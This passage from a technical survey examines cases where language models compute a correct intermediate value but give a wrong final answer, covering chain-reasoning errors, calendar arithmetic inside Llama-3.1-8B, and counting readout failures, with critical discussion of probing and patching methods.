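At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 gave wrong answers to 31 of 450 problems. Rao and colleagues report that in all 31, it carried out the seven steps correctly, arrived at True, and then answered False. This is a representational failure with respect to the chain's value, and a clearer one than writing the wrong month, because the model only had to repeat its last result.

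Several checks support this account. A second set of 300 problems at the same depth produced 34 errors, and a program confirmed that each had a correct last step and a wrong declared answer. In chains that mixed different operators, 17 of Claude's 19 errors were of the same kind. When a prompt made Claude explicitly look up every step, all the errors in the second set disappeared. Rao and colleagues put the original 31 chains into new conversations and asked what the last step had computed. Claude answered correctly all 31 times and GPT-4o 30 times.

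The new conversations show that the written result was easy to read, but not why Claude failed to use it the first time. They therefore don't establish Rao and colleagues' conclusion that the fault lies in how the model generates text, one token after another. When Rao and colleagues reran the problems at temperature 0, which should amount to greedy decoding, only 46 per cent of the 31 errors recurred. The overall rate was steadier, with 57 errors of this kind in 900 attempts at temperature 0 and 51 in 900 at temperature 1, where the choice of token is more random.

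In all 31 errors, the recorded answer was False and the correct answer was True. Claude may have a bias towards False after a long chain, but the pattern is also a reason to check the program that extracts the answers, which could mistakenly pick up one of the many instances of "False" in a written chain. Rao and colleagues found a different measurement error in their own set-up. GPT-4o scored 44 per cent on ZENT at depth 5 with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut its reasoning short, and 100 per cent with a limit of 2,048.

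The effect is also narrow. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini made no errors at depth 7, and Claude Sonnet 4 returned to at least 97.5 per cent accuracy in every group of operators at depth 8.

GPT-4o had a different problem at depth 2, where it tended to answer without showing steps. It gave one-token answers to all 50 "exclusive or" problems and got 62 per cent right. It got only 36 per cent right on TARN, but in a follow-up, asking it to show its steps raised its score from 33 to 100 per cent. The short answers aren't enough to tell whether GPT-4o failed to compute the intermediate values or computed them and lost them, but the gain from written steps fits the first explanation better.

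Other experiments confirm that correct written steps do not guarantee a correct answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave a model correct steps followed by a planted sentence stating a wrong answer. The model repeated the wrong answer in 63 per cent of 500 trials and gave the right one in 28 per cent. Without the planted sentence, it was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent when it saw only the question, so it could use the steps. Claude's chains contained no planted answer, so they would need a different explanation.

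Errors of this type are probably a minority. In a graduate economics exam described in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), the final answer followed from the reasoning shown in about 85 per cent of responses. Adding a misleading detail to the questions hardly changed that share but sharply reduced the number of answers with correct reasoning. When the models were wrong, their answers mostly followed from faulty reasoning.

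### What transcripts cannot settle

A failure in which True becomes False is easy to classify, but most failures take more judgement. Exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an idea and then drops it, caused the most disagreement between raters in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). The study also found the reverse of the Novel Operator errors in 24 responses, which had an error in the reasoning but a correct final answer. In two of them, the model had no valid argument and reached the correct answer by luck.

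Researchers often use another language model to classify failures, and its instructions can determine the result. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) used GPT-5 to assign each failure exactly one of four labels. The instructions required the label "overthinking" if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning without becoming the final answer. A model that guessed the right number in passing and then made an arithmetic slip would therefore get the same label as one that solved the problem and then switched to a different answer, even though only the second clearly had the answer.

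*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) measured how much such choices matter, using 2,316 responses to school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The 12 models ranged from weak open ones to recent systems such as Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 also checked each response for several kinds of failure, especially cases where a model notices a required part of the problem and then drops or misapplies it.

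Half of the failures (50.1 per cent) showed evidence of more than one kind of error. A program gave each failure a single label by testing for the kinds in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Depending on the order alone, the share labelled as noticed-and-dropped ranged from 26.4 to 76.4 per cent.

Native speakers then judged 179 of the responses. Beesetty compared their verdicts with the inspector's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

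κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.932 for whether the final answer was correct. The inspector and the native speakers agreed in 50.7 per cent of cases on whether a failure was of the noticed-and-dropped kind. Chance alone would produce 45.7 per cent agreement, so kappa was only 0.09.

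A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.659 on the 121 responses that both groups could classify, so the category was clear enough for people to apply fairly consistently. When Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions written for the human raters, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on 106 responses. Most of the disagreement had therefore come from the original prompt rather than the model. Because the study covers one category of failure and only eight problem structures, its figures may not carry over to labels such as "arithmetic error" and "formatting error", but those labels need a similar check before anyone can assume they are reliable.

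Some of the disagreement also came from faulty questions. One problem asks what share of 900 puppies have spots, and the reference answer is 801, or 89 per cent. The Bengali and Chinese translations omit the phrase indicating that 702 of the puppies have spots. The right answer to the translated problem is therefore 99 out of 900, or 11 per cent, which the Bengali responses tended to give. Across the 32 sampled responses to this problem and its variant in those two languages, the inspector found 27 cases of a model mentioning a detail and then dropping it, while the two groups of native speakers found 4 and 8.

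## Months, weekdays and hours: a correct sum that becomes a wrong answer

Researchers can search an open model's hidden states for the correct value instead of trying to infer its presence from a transcript. Feucht and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock. They found that in many cases where the model named the wrong month, it had already computed the correct sum.

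### Where the wrong answers occur

For each question, the model must name the month, day or hour that comes a given number of steps after a starting one. The steps run up to two full cycles (24 months, 14 days or 48 hours), and the test covers every combination. As a control, Feucht and colleagues gave the model 10,000 plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100, such as "6+8=", and it got 97.2 per cent right.

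They assigned each calendar question a sum, counting January and Monday as 1 and taking each hour as its own number. "Two months after August" has the sum 10, which is within the year, while "six months after August" has the sum 14, which is past the end of it.

| Task | Questions | Accuracy overall | Sum stays within one cycle | Sum passes the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
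| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |

The model correctly answers all 66 months questions with a sum of 12 or less. All 100 of its mistakes are on the other 222, where the sum goes past December. It gets 68.1 per cent right for sums from 13 to 24, and 30.8 per cent for sums from 25 to 36.

Earlier work had suggested that models might not need a sum. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states for the twelve months lie in a circle, and moving a state to another point on the circle changes the answer. A model with such a circle could find six months after August by going halfway round. The accuracies in the table don't fit this method, because it would make four months after November no harder than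 four months after January. Feucht and colleagues also looked for a circle of answer months at the last token position, but could find one reliably only from layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had begun to form.

### Tracing the sum to layer 18

Feucht and colleagues began by copying the model's entire hidden state at one position from one prompt into another. When they copied the state at the last position at layer 15 from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday", the model answered Saturday, which is two days after Thursday. This kind of copying worked 81 per cent of the time. The number of days had therefore reached the last position by layer 15, but the starting day had not. Changing the starting day at its own position stops having any effect after about layer 17, which suggests that it reaches the last position slightly later.

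Once both numbers are at the last position, copying the whole state moves them together. Separating them takes a method that copies only part of the state. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced for this purpose. The researcher names a variable, such as the starting month, and works out what the answer should be if that variable took its value from another prompt. An optimisation procedure then searches for a few directions in the hidden state such that copying only those directions produces that answer. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The patch itself is:

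h_new = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Here h_o is the hidden state to be changed and h_c is the state from the other prompt. The columns of R are the chosen directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Rᵀh gives the component of h along each direction. The formula replaces these components of h_o with those of h_c and leaves the rest of h_o unchanged.

As an invented example, suppose each state has three numbers and there is a single direction, with R = (0.6, 0.8, 0), h_o = (10, 0, 7) and h_c = (5, 10, 3). The readings are 6 for h_o and 3 + 8 = 11 for h_c, a difference of 5. The patch adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0) to h_o, which gives (13, 4, 7). Its reading is 11, the same as for h_c, and its third number is still 7.

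For each task, Feucht and colleagues trained the directions on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested them on 512 others. Just before the feed-forward component of layer 18, one set of eight directions carried the starting month and another carried the number of months to add, which the patch transferred correctly in 97.5 per cent of test pairs. Immediately after that component, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and patching eight directions for the answer succeeded in 85.2 per cent of pairs.

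For weekdays, hours and plain addition, the feed-forward component at layer 18 also takes in two inputs and outputs a combined result, although Feucht and colleagues trained the directions separately for each task.

*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) found a similar order of events with a different kind of intervention. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, changing the state at the starting month or at the number of months affected the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. In the last third, changing the state at the last position had the larger effect. These results fit a process in which early layers handle the inputs and later ones produce the month's name, but they don't show that the models add.

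### How the model represents and adds numbers

Feucht and colleagues then tested whether the model represents the combined result, a number n, by its position on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, so its position depends only on the remainder when n is divided by T. These positions are called Fourier features, after the mathematical technique of building functions from waves.

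To find them, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition prompts to predict the sine and cosine of the sum's angle for every period up to 150. They chose the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all divisors of 100. Using the same probes, they also found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 in the questions about months, although months repeat every 12.

The table works through 6 + 8 on each circle.

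| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

On the circle with period 10, for example, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. The angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 4. The first three rows show only that the sum ends in 4. Adding the other circles narrows the possibilities to 14, 114, 214 and so on.

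The circle with period 100 could in principle distinguish all the numbers up to 100 on its own, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. On the circle with period 2, they are on opposite sides. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this research took place, suggests that the circles with short periods make up for the imprecision of those with long periods. This fits a result from Feucht and colleagues. When they switched off two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, some of the probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

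Levy and Geva (2024) found more evidence for this kind of representation in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They trained probes that place each digit of a number on its own circle, and recovered every digit correctly for about 91 per cent of numbers in Llama 3 8B. A probe for the whole value on a single circle succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. When the model added seven numbers and got the total wrong, it was usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as you would expect from a system that handles digits separately.

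A small part of layer 18 does most of the adding. Each neuron in the feed-forward component calculates a number from the hidden state, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the state. Feucht and colleagues selected the 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the total, whose vectors overlap most with the directions that carry the sum in plain addition. These neurons form groups, one for each period.

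Adding two angles requires multiplication, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The neurons in this model are suited to this because each multiplies two values computed from the hidden state. On the hours questions, 17 of the 28 neurons have one value that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add.

The next table shows what happened when Feucht and colleagues set the output of some neurons in layer 18 to zero. The calendar rows cover shifts of up to one cycle.

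| Task | Normal accuracy | The 28 neurons off | All the others off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons matter in all four tasks, but accuracy without them stays well above chance, so the model must have other ways to reach an answer. The circles don't explain everything either. Feucht and colleagues had to make the positions on the circles ten times as strong as normal to get the model to answer as if the sum were a different number, and even then the method failed on some prompts. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

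*Algorithms in a real LLM* (Yudin, 2026), an independent replication, reproduced the probes and the steering. Changing the sum produced the intended month 79 per cent of the time at five times the normal strength, but 66 per cent at ten times. When Yudin removed the twelve probe directions from layer 18, however, accuracy on months fell only from 66 to 62 per cent. In a larger test, removing such directions from layers 15 to 22 together lowered accuracy from 83 to 44 per cent, still far above chance.

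Yudin concludes that the model keeps several copies of the sum, some in a form the probes can't read. But the size of the effect is uncertain. On weekdays, removing twelve directions at layer 18 lowered accuracy from 69 to 67 per cent in one experiment and to about 25 per cent in another. Yudin doesn't explain the difference.

### Moving the sum into an addition prompt

If the model represents "six months after August" as an ordinary 14 at layer 18, that 14 should also work in a prompt unrelated to months. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the hidden state from questions about months into prompts of the form "a+b=". They copied only the directions that carry the answer in either task, at most 24 out of 4,096. The model should then write 14, whatever a and b are.

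The model wrote the expected sum in over 60 per cent of cases. The patch never made it more likely to write the name of a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but the model wrote different numbers for them after the patch. The copied state therefore contained the sum, which the model had not yet converted into a month.

The most important result is that the patch still produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions on questions the model had answered wrongly. Judged by the sum, these cases are conversion failures.

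The patch produces the correct sum about as often for these questions as for months questions in general. If faulty addition had caused many of the errors, the rate for these questions should be lower.

The patch also raised the probability of the expected sum plus 100, so 114 sometimes scored higher than 14. Feucht and colleagues call this an echo and count it as a success in the figure of over 60 per cent. They don't say whether the 63 per cent also includes echoes. If it doesn't, including them could only raise it, so the comparison holds either way.

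Counting 114 as a success is reasonable if the aim is to find out what the model had computed for the months question. The numbers 14 and 114 have the same position on all six circles, and no months question has a sum above 36. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds digit when it works with months, so the patch doesn't supply one. But these figures don't show how often the model wrote exactly 14.

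### Why this is stronger evidence than a probe

A linear probe could output the right sum even if the model had never added the numbers. Suppose a hidden state carries 6 along one direction and 8 along another. A probe that adds the two readings would output 14, but the probe would have done the addition. Geiger and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a network that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the network had only stored the two words side by side.

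In the patching experiment, the model's own later layers produced the number from the copied state. They probably did not receive 6 and 8 separately and then add them, because the patch worked best at the output of layer 18, where the starting month could no longer be changed cleanly by itself.

The way the directions were trained also makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of fitting. For the months task, the procedure optimised the directions to produce the right month name, which is the same for sums of 9 and 21, so nothing in that objective favoured separating the two sums. The procedure also used only prompts that the model answers correctly, so it could not have fitted the directions to the wrong answers.

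*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that copying a learned direction can produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This may be happening if copying the direction has a larger effect than copying the entire state at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which copying one direction reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7 per cent, while copying the whole component produced no such reduction.

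Within the calendar tasks, from about layer 18 onwards, copying the entire hidden state at the last position also changes the answer, so that effect doesn't depend on the learned directions. Running the same check on patches from months into addition would make the 63 per cent figure more reliable.

The evidence is less clear for weekdays and hours. Patching from weekdays into addition gave numbers that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Feucht and colleagues adjusted for this after seeing the results, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Their steering experiments worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. Hours have a different problem, because the answer is itself a number. If the patch comes from a later layer, the model writes the hour after the wrap-around (1 for a sum of 25, for example) instead of the sum. This suggests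 that the conversion takes place after layer 18.

### Which wrong months the model names

Feucht and colleagues charted the model's output probabilities for each sum and found that the errors for larger sums mostly lay at fixed distances from the right answer, though they give no counts. If the model had lost the information about the sum, its answers would more likely be spread over many months.

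A faulty conversion could put every wrong answer the same distance from the right one. If a model subtracted 10 instead of 12, it would turn 14 into April and 15 into May, always two months late. This example is hypothetical, and Feucht and colleagues don't propose a rule that explains the errors.

A more direct test is to patch in the opposite direction, from plain addition into months questions. As the sums grew, the model made more mistakes, and these closely matched its mistakes on ordinary months questions. Since the sum came from a task the model nearly always gets right, the errors come from what the later layers do with the sum, not from difficulty in reading the name of a month or adding to it.

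### Can the model do the missing step?

The later layers have to find the remainder after division by 12, and Llama-3.1-8B is poor at explicit remainders. Feucht and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", where "mod k" means the remainder after dividing by k. Accuracy was low for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. Even when they tested those three values on sums no larger than the ones in the calendar tasks, the model did worse than on the calendar questions. The model may therefore be unable to calculate the remainder, which would make this part of the failure computational.

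For shifts of up to a year, results with another prompt count against this explanation. Engels and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to complete sentences such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", and it got 143 of 144 right. Of these questions, 78 go past the end of the year, so it got at least 77 of those right. Yet it had almost no success with explicit remainders. A model can evidently wrap around the year without being able to answer a question about "mod 12", perhaps because it has learned which month goes with each sum.

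Haim and McNamee used the same wording with Llama-3.1-8B itself and report an accuracy of 95 per cent. That allows at most 7 mistakes, so the model answered at least 71 of the 78 wrap-around questions correctly. With the question-and-answer prompt from Feucht and colleagues, it answered only 52 of the same 78 correctly. Haim and McNamee also scored the answers differently, comparing only the logits of the twelve months. But most of the errors that Feucht and colleagues charted were other months, and this restriction would not remove them. The difference in accuracy is therefore more likely due to the wording of the prompt.

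Accuracy can also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In two further prompts, accuracy on shifts of up to a year was 51 per cent when the question asked for the month of a birthday and 19 per cent when it asked when a pregnant woman would give birth. Switching off the 28 neurons lowered both scores, so the model still relies on the same addition. Feucht and colleagues report the 63 per cent figure only for their main prompt, so the extra errors could come from the conversion or from an earlier step.

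The objection is harder to dismiss for larger sums. Neither Engels and colleagues nor Haim and McNamee tested shifts of more than twelve months. With the main prompt, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered fewer than a third of the questions with sums from 25 to 36. It may have no reliable way to convert these sums into months, even though it can calculate them.

To settle the matter, we would need to know how the later layers turn a sum into a month, which Feucht and colleagues leave for future work. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. The model might handle a question such as "What month is four months before July?" differently. Yudin found preliminary signs of a partial version of the addition mechanism in Qwen 2.5 7B, with strong probes only for periods 2 and 100. Haim and McNamee report that Qwen 2.5 7B gets 70 per cent of the months questions right and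 Mistral 7B gets 85 per cent, but they didn't test whether these models have the correct sum when they name the wrong month.

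## Counting: a readable count and a wrong number in the answer

Counting is a simpler test than the calendar because the answer needs no conversion. A model that has counted to ten only has to write "10". If it has the right count but writes "8", that is a readout failure. Three studies from 2026 report this failure in open models but explain it differently. Venkatesh attributes it to a late layer that changes which number scores highest, and Garcia to the output head, whose rows for the digits are almost at right angles to the direction that encodes the count. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, argue that models fail in different ways, so a fix for one may not work for another.

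Newer models, even small ones, count short lists well. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the items in lists of up to 20, after three worked examples and with no written reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B was right 96 per cent of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B was right every time.

### Ten apples and the answer "8"

In the main prompt, Venkatesh writes the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asks how many times it appears. A second prompt replaces one "apple" with "banana", so the right answer is 9. In a third, Venkatesh lists ten different words and asks how many there are. The models use greedy decoding, so each gives the same answer every time.

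| Model | Ten apples | Nine apples and a banana | Ten different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 8 | 10 |

To test whether the models represent the right count, Venkatesh fitted a linear probe to each layer's hidden state at the last position. Venkatesh used only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples, and tested the probe on each prompt after fitting it to the other twelve. The probe was scored by R², the share of the variation in the true count that its predictions account for, with 1 being a perfect score.

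In Llama-3.2-1B, R² was above 0.99 from the first layer onwards. For counts from 3 to 15, that means a typical error of less than 0.4, so rounding usually gives the right number. In Llama-3.2-3B, R² fell to 0.93 by the last layer, which means a typical error of about 1. The exact count may be partly lost by then, even though a rough count is still easy to read.

These prompts have a serious confound. Each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer, so the count and the last token's position always rise together. A probe that reads position would do just as well as one that reads the count.

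The model itself might also use position. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models count the items in a list by reading position information from the last item, though they did not test this. That method gives the correct number of apples when all ten words are "apple", but not when one is "banana", because the list still has ten words but only nine apples. Qwen2.5-3B answers 10 to both prompts, as we would expect if it were reporting the length of the list.

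The banana prompts would also make a good control for the probe. If the probe predicted 9 for nine apples and a banana, and 10 for ten apples, its predictions could not depend on list length alone. Venkatesh reports probes only for lists of repeated words and lists of different words, and in both the count equals the length.

### A late layer that changes the leading number

Venkatesh then used the logit lens to see which number scores highest at each layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the highest-scoring token for the ten-apple prompt isn't a number until layer 13. The leading number is 12 going into layer 14 and after that layer's attention component, but it changes to 8 after the feed-forward component and stays there. The right answer, 10, is among the five highest-scoring tokens in the last layers but never comes first.

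According to the logit lens, the feed-forward component in layer 14 mostly replaces one wrong number with another. Just before this component acts, 12 is the leading number for every list of 8 to 15 words in the test, even when the correct count is 10. This conflicts with Venkatesh's conclusion that the component overwrites a correct count.

Llama-3.2-3B fits the explanation better. With a list of ten apples, 10 is the leading number before the feed-forward component of layer 26, and 14 is the leading number after it. But 10 also leads before this component for lists of 11 and 12 words.

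If a layer overwrites the right answer, switching it off should bring that answer back. Venkatesh tried this in both Llama models by setting the feed-forward component's output to zero. In the larger model, Venkatesh also replaced the output with its average on prompts that list different words.

| Words in the list | 1B, unchanged | 1B, layer 14 set to zero | 3B, layer 26 set to zero | 3B, layer 26 set to its average |
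|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, the change never corrects a wrong answer. It changes the answer from 8 to 16 for the two longest lists, makes the one right answer wrong, and has no effect on the ten-apple prompt that the explanation is mainly about. Layer 14 influences some of the answers, but removing it doesn't make the model write the right count.

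The results from the 3B model give more support. Both changes move the logits towards the right answer at every length. With the average output, the model answers correctly for 8, 9 and 11 words but still answers 11 for ten apples. The average came from prompts that list different words, and the model also answers 11 when asked to count ten of those, so the replacement may itself push the answer towards 11.

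### What sets off the wrong answer

Small changes to the prompt work better than removing a layer. In the 3B model, separating the apples with line breaks or vertical bars produces the right answer, just as commas do. Layer 26 adds 1.75 to the wrong answer's lead over the right one when the separators are spaces, but reduces that lead by 2.1 to 4.1 with the other separators.

The benefit of commas is less clear for the other two models that fail on ten apples. Commas don't help the 1B model count the apples, and they make it answer 14 for ten different words, which it counts correctly when spaces separate them. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Venkatesh's main table shows that commas correct the answer, but an appendix states that no separator does.

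The answer also depends on how the question is worded. When the prompt asks "How many times does the word 'apple' appear", the 3B model answers 10. The leading number entering layer 26 is 10 with both this wording and the original, but the layer changes it to 14 only with the original. Something in the hidden state other than the leading number must therefore determine what the layer does.

The 1B model's answer also depends on which word is repeated. The model answers 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X", 9 for ten copies of the digit 7, and 10 for ten copies of the digit 1 or 0, so its output head can produce "10" in reply to the same instruction.

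In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) report a similar late change when models count letters in a word. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on words in which a letter appears one, two or three times. Accuracy was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1. Probes trained on other words could read the right count at the last token of the word with over 80 per cent accuracy in most layers.

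For Qwen2.5-3B, probes at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, were less than 80 per cent accurate. Some of the information may never reach that position, which would be a problem with attention rather than with a late layer overwriting it.

Datta and colleagues also used the logit lens on questions that the models got wrong, and found that the gap in probability between the model's answer and the right one widened in the last layers. They interpret this as suppression of the right answer. But the sample contained only wrong answers, so the wrong number had to lead by the end. The gap would also widen if the last layers produced a default guess because they had no usable count.

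### A count at right angles to the digits

Garcia avoids the problem of position by using passages that mention several kinds of animal and asking how many there are of one kind. The 4,320 prompts separately vary the count, the number of other animals, the length of the passage and the spacing of the mentions, so a model can't infer the count from length alone.

In Qwen3-8B, a probe on the average hidden state at the mentions of the animal reached an R² of 0.997. With shuffled counts, R² was about −0.04, so the probe doesn't owe its success to flexible fitting. Garcia then compared the probe's direction with the output head's rows for the numbers, using the cosine of the angle between them:

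cos(a, b) = a · b / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Its absolute value averaged 0.016 and did not exceed 0.032 in any layer.

An invented example with only two numbers in each hidden state shows why this could be a problem. Suppose the probe's direction is (0.8, 0.6), the row for "4" is (−0.6, 0.8) and the row for "7" is (−0.9, 1.2). Both rows are at right angles to the probe's direction.

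| Passage | Hidden state | Probe reading | Logit of "4" | Logit of "7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cats | (2, 4) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Seven cats | (4.4, 5.8) | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Both numbers in the hidden state change with the count, and the probe reads the count perfectly. The logits don't change, so the model answers "7" both times. Changing the row for "7" to (−0.14, 0.52) would fix this. The logit for "7" would then be 1.8 for four cats and 2.4 for seven, while the logit for "4" would still be 2, so the model would answer correctly both times.

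Small cosines are normal in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where a random direction has a cosine of about 0.013. Garcia therefore needed to show that directions the model uses for its output have higher cosines. A probe for the token the model was about to write had a cosine of 0.115. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test the model answers fairly well, the cosines with the rows for the answer letters were between 0.31 and 0.48.

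Another of Garcia's results weakens the explanation. On counting questions in more natural language, such as how many dogs someone saw in a park, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer 88.7 per cent of the time. The cosine there was 0.015, about as low as on the prompts where the model fails, so a low cosine can't be enough to cause the failure.

The likely reason is that the probe finds one direction from which the count is readable, and there may be others. Later layers can also convert the count from a direction the output head can't use into one it can. In the natural-language test, the best probe was at layer 1, long before the output head.

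Garcia suggests that training makes the angle nearly 90 degrees. Digits in ordinary text mostly appear in places like dates and numbered lists, so training fits their rows to those contexts and not to counting. There is some evidence for this: training the digit rows on counting examples raised the cosine from 0.0074 to 0.0280, while training them on sums left it at about 0.01.

### Repairs that retrain part of the model

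Garcia's nine-row repair, described earlier, changes the output head much as in the example above. When the model could choose only among digits, it was right for 60.7 per cent of passages overall, but for over 90 per cent of those with one or two animals and only 31 per cent of those with seven. Yet the probe was at least 96 per cent accurate for every count.

Garcia argues that changing the digit rows can't achieve much more than this, because adding 50 more rows to the training gave no further improvement. But in the same study, a classifier trained on the final hidden states identified the right digit every time. Such a classifier has the same form as a new set of nine rows, apart from a constant for each digit. This suggests that better rows exist than those the repair found, unless the classifier's prompts were easier.

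The repair made the model worse at free writing. In one test that allowed eight tokens for the answer, the original model was right 25.5 per cent of the time, but the repaired model never wrote a digit. The new rows separated the digits from one another, but other tokens scored higher.

Garcia tested this competition separately by lengthening the digit rows without changing their direction. These rows are shorter than average, which tends to give digits lower logits. Tripling their length raised accuracy over the full vocabulary from 0 to 26.5 per cent, almost exactly the model's accuracy when restricted to digits. The short rows therefore explain why digits get lower logits than spaces and punctuation, but not why the wrong digit gets a higher logit than the right one.

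The larger repair raised accuracy in free writing from 7.2 to 83.1 per cent using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices alongside them. Here, the matrices were added to the parts of attention that help determine which positions it takes information from and what information it moves. The 83.1 per cent is an average over five runs on a mix of counting animals, counting letters and adding, with results ranging from 71.5 to 89.0 per cent. Three runs on counting animals alone reached 94.5 to 97.0 per cent.

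Garcia takes this as evidence that the original fault lay partly in attention. After the training, the right digit's median rank among all tokens at the last layer improved from about 56,000th to first. But a comparison with one run per option doesn't single out attention. Training the feed-forward components instead gave 96.0 per cent accuracy, against 63.5 per cent for the same parts of attention as before. Training the keys, another part of attention, put the right digit first but gave only 49.5 per cent, so the ranking doesn't reliably predict the written answer.

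Both repairs train the model on counting examples with the right answers supplied. They show that a small change to the weights is enough for the model to write the count, but the repaired model is not the one that failed. Garcia also tried a method that leaves the weights unchanged, adding 100 to the logit of whichever digit the probe predicts. This gave the right digit 98.7 per cent of the time, the same as the probe. The result confirms that the probe can read the count, but the method bypasses the model's own way of choosing an answer.

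The size of any repair also depends on the original model's score, which varies greatly with the prompt and the scoring rule. All the scores below are for free writing by the unmodified Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Main test, the baseline for the 83.1 per cent | 7.2% |
| Plain prompt, first whole number within 8 tokens | 38.8% |
| A second test with 8 tokens | 25.5% |
| Plain prompt, 15 tokens | 0.1% |
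| Natural-language questions in chat format, 15 tokens | 88.7% |

Garcia warns against comparing these rows. The 0.1 per cent probably reflects the scoring, since in the same test most errors under another method were replies that put words before the digit. Format also affects the repairs. Digit rows trained on the artificial passages lowered accuracy in chat format from 91 to about 45 per cent.

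### The same lists, different wrong numbers

Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven larger models the same 1,300 lists. Each list had 3 to 15 items in brackets, and the prompt asked for the number of items as a single integer. The items were common English words, rare words, words from one other language, words from a mixture of languages, or random strings of letters and digits.

The models' errors on common words follow different patterns.

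| Model | Correct | Wrong answers that were too low | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 75% | A nearby even number for an odd length |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 46% | A nearby even number for an odd length |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 11% | A number that is too high |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 92% | An even number for an odd length |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 94% | An even number for an odd length |
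| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 95% | One of a few middling numbers, such as 11, 8 or 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 99% | A number that is too low |

Qwen2.5-32B gave the right count for all 20 lists of ten common words, one of the 20 lists of eleven, and none of the 20 lists of fifteen. It tended to answer 12 for eleven words and 14 for fifteen.

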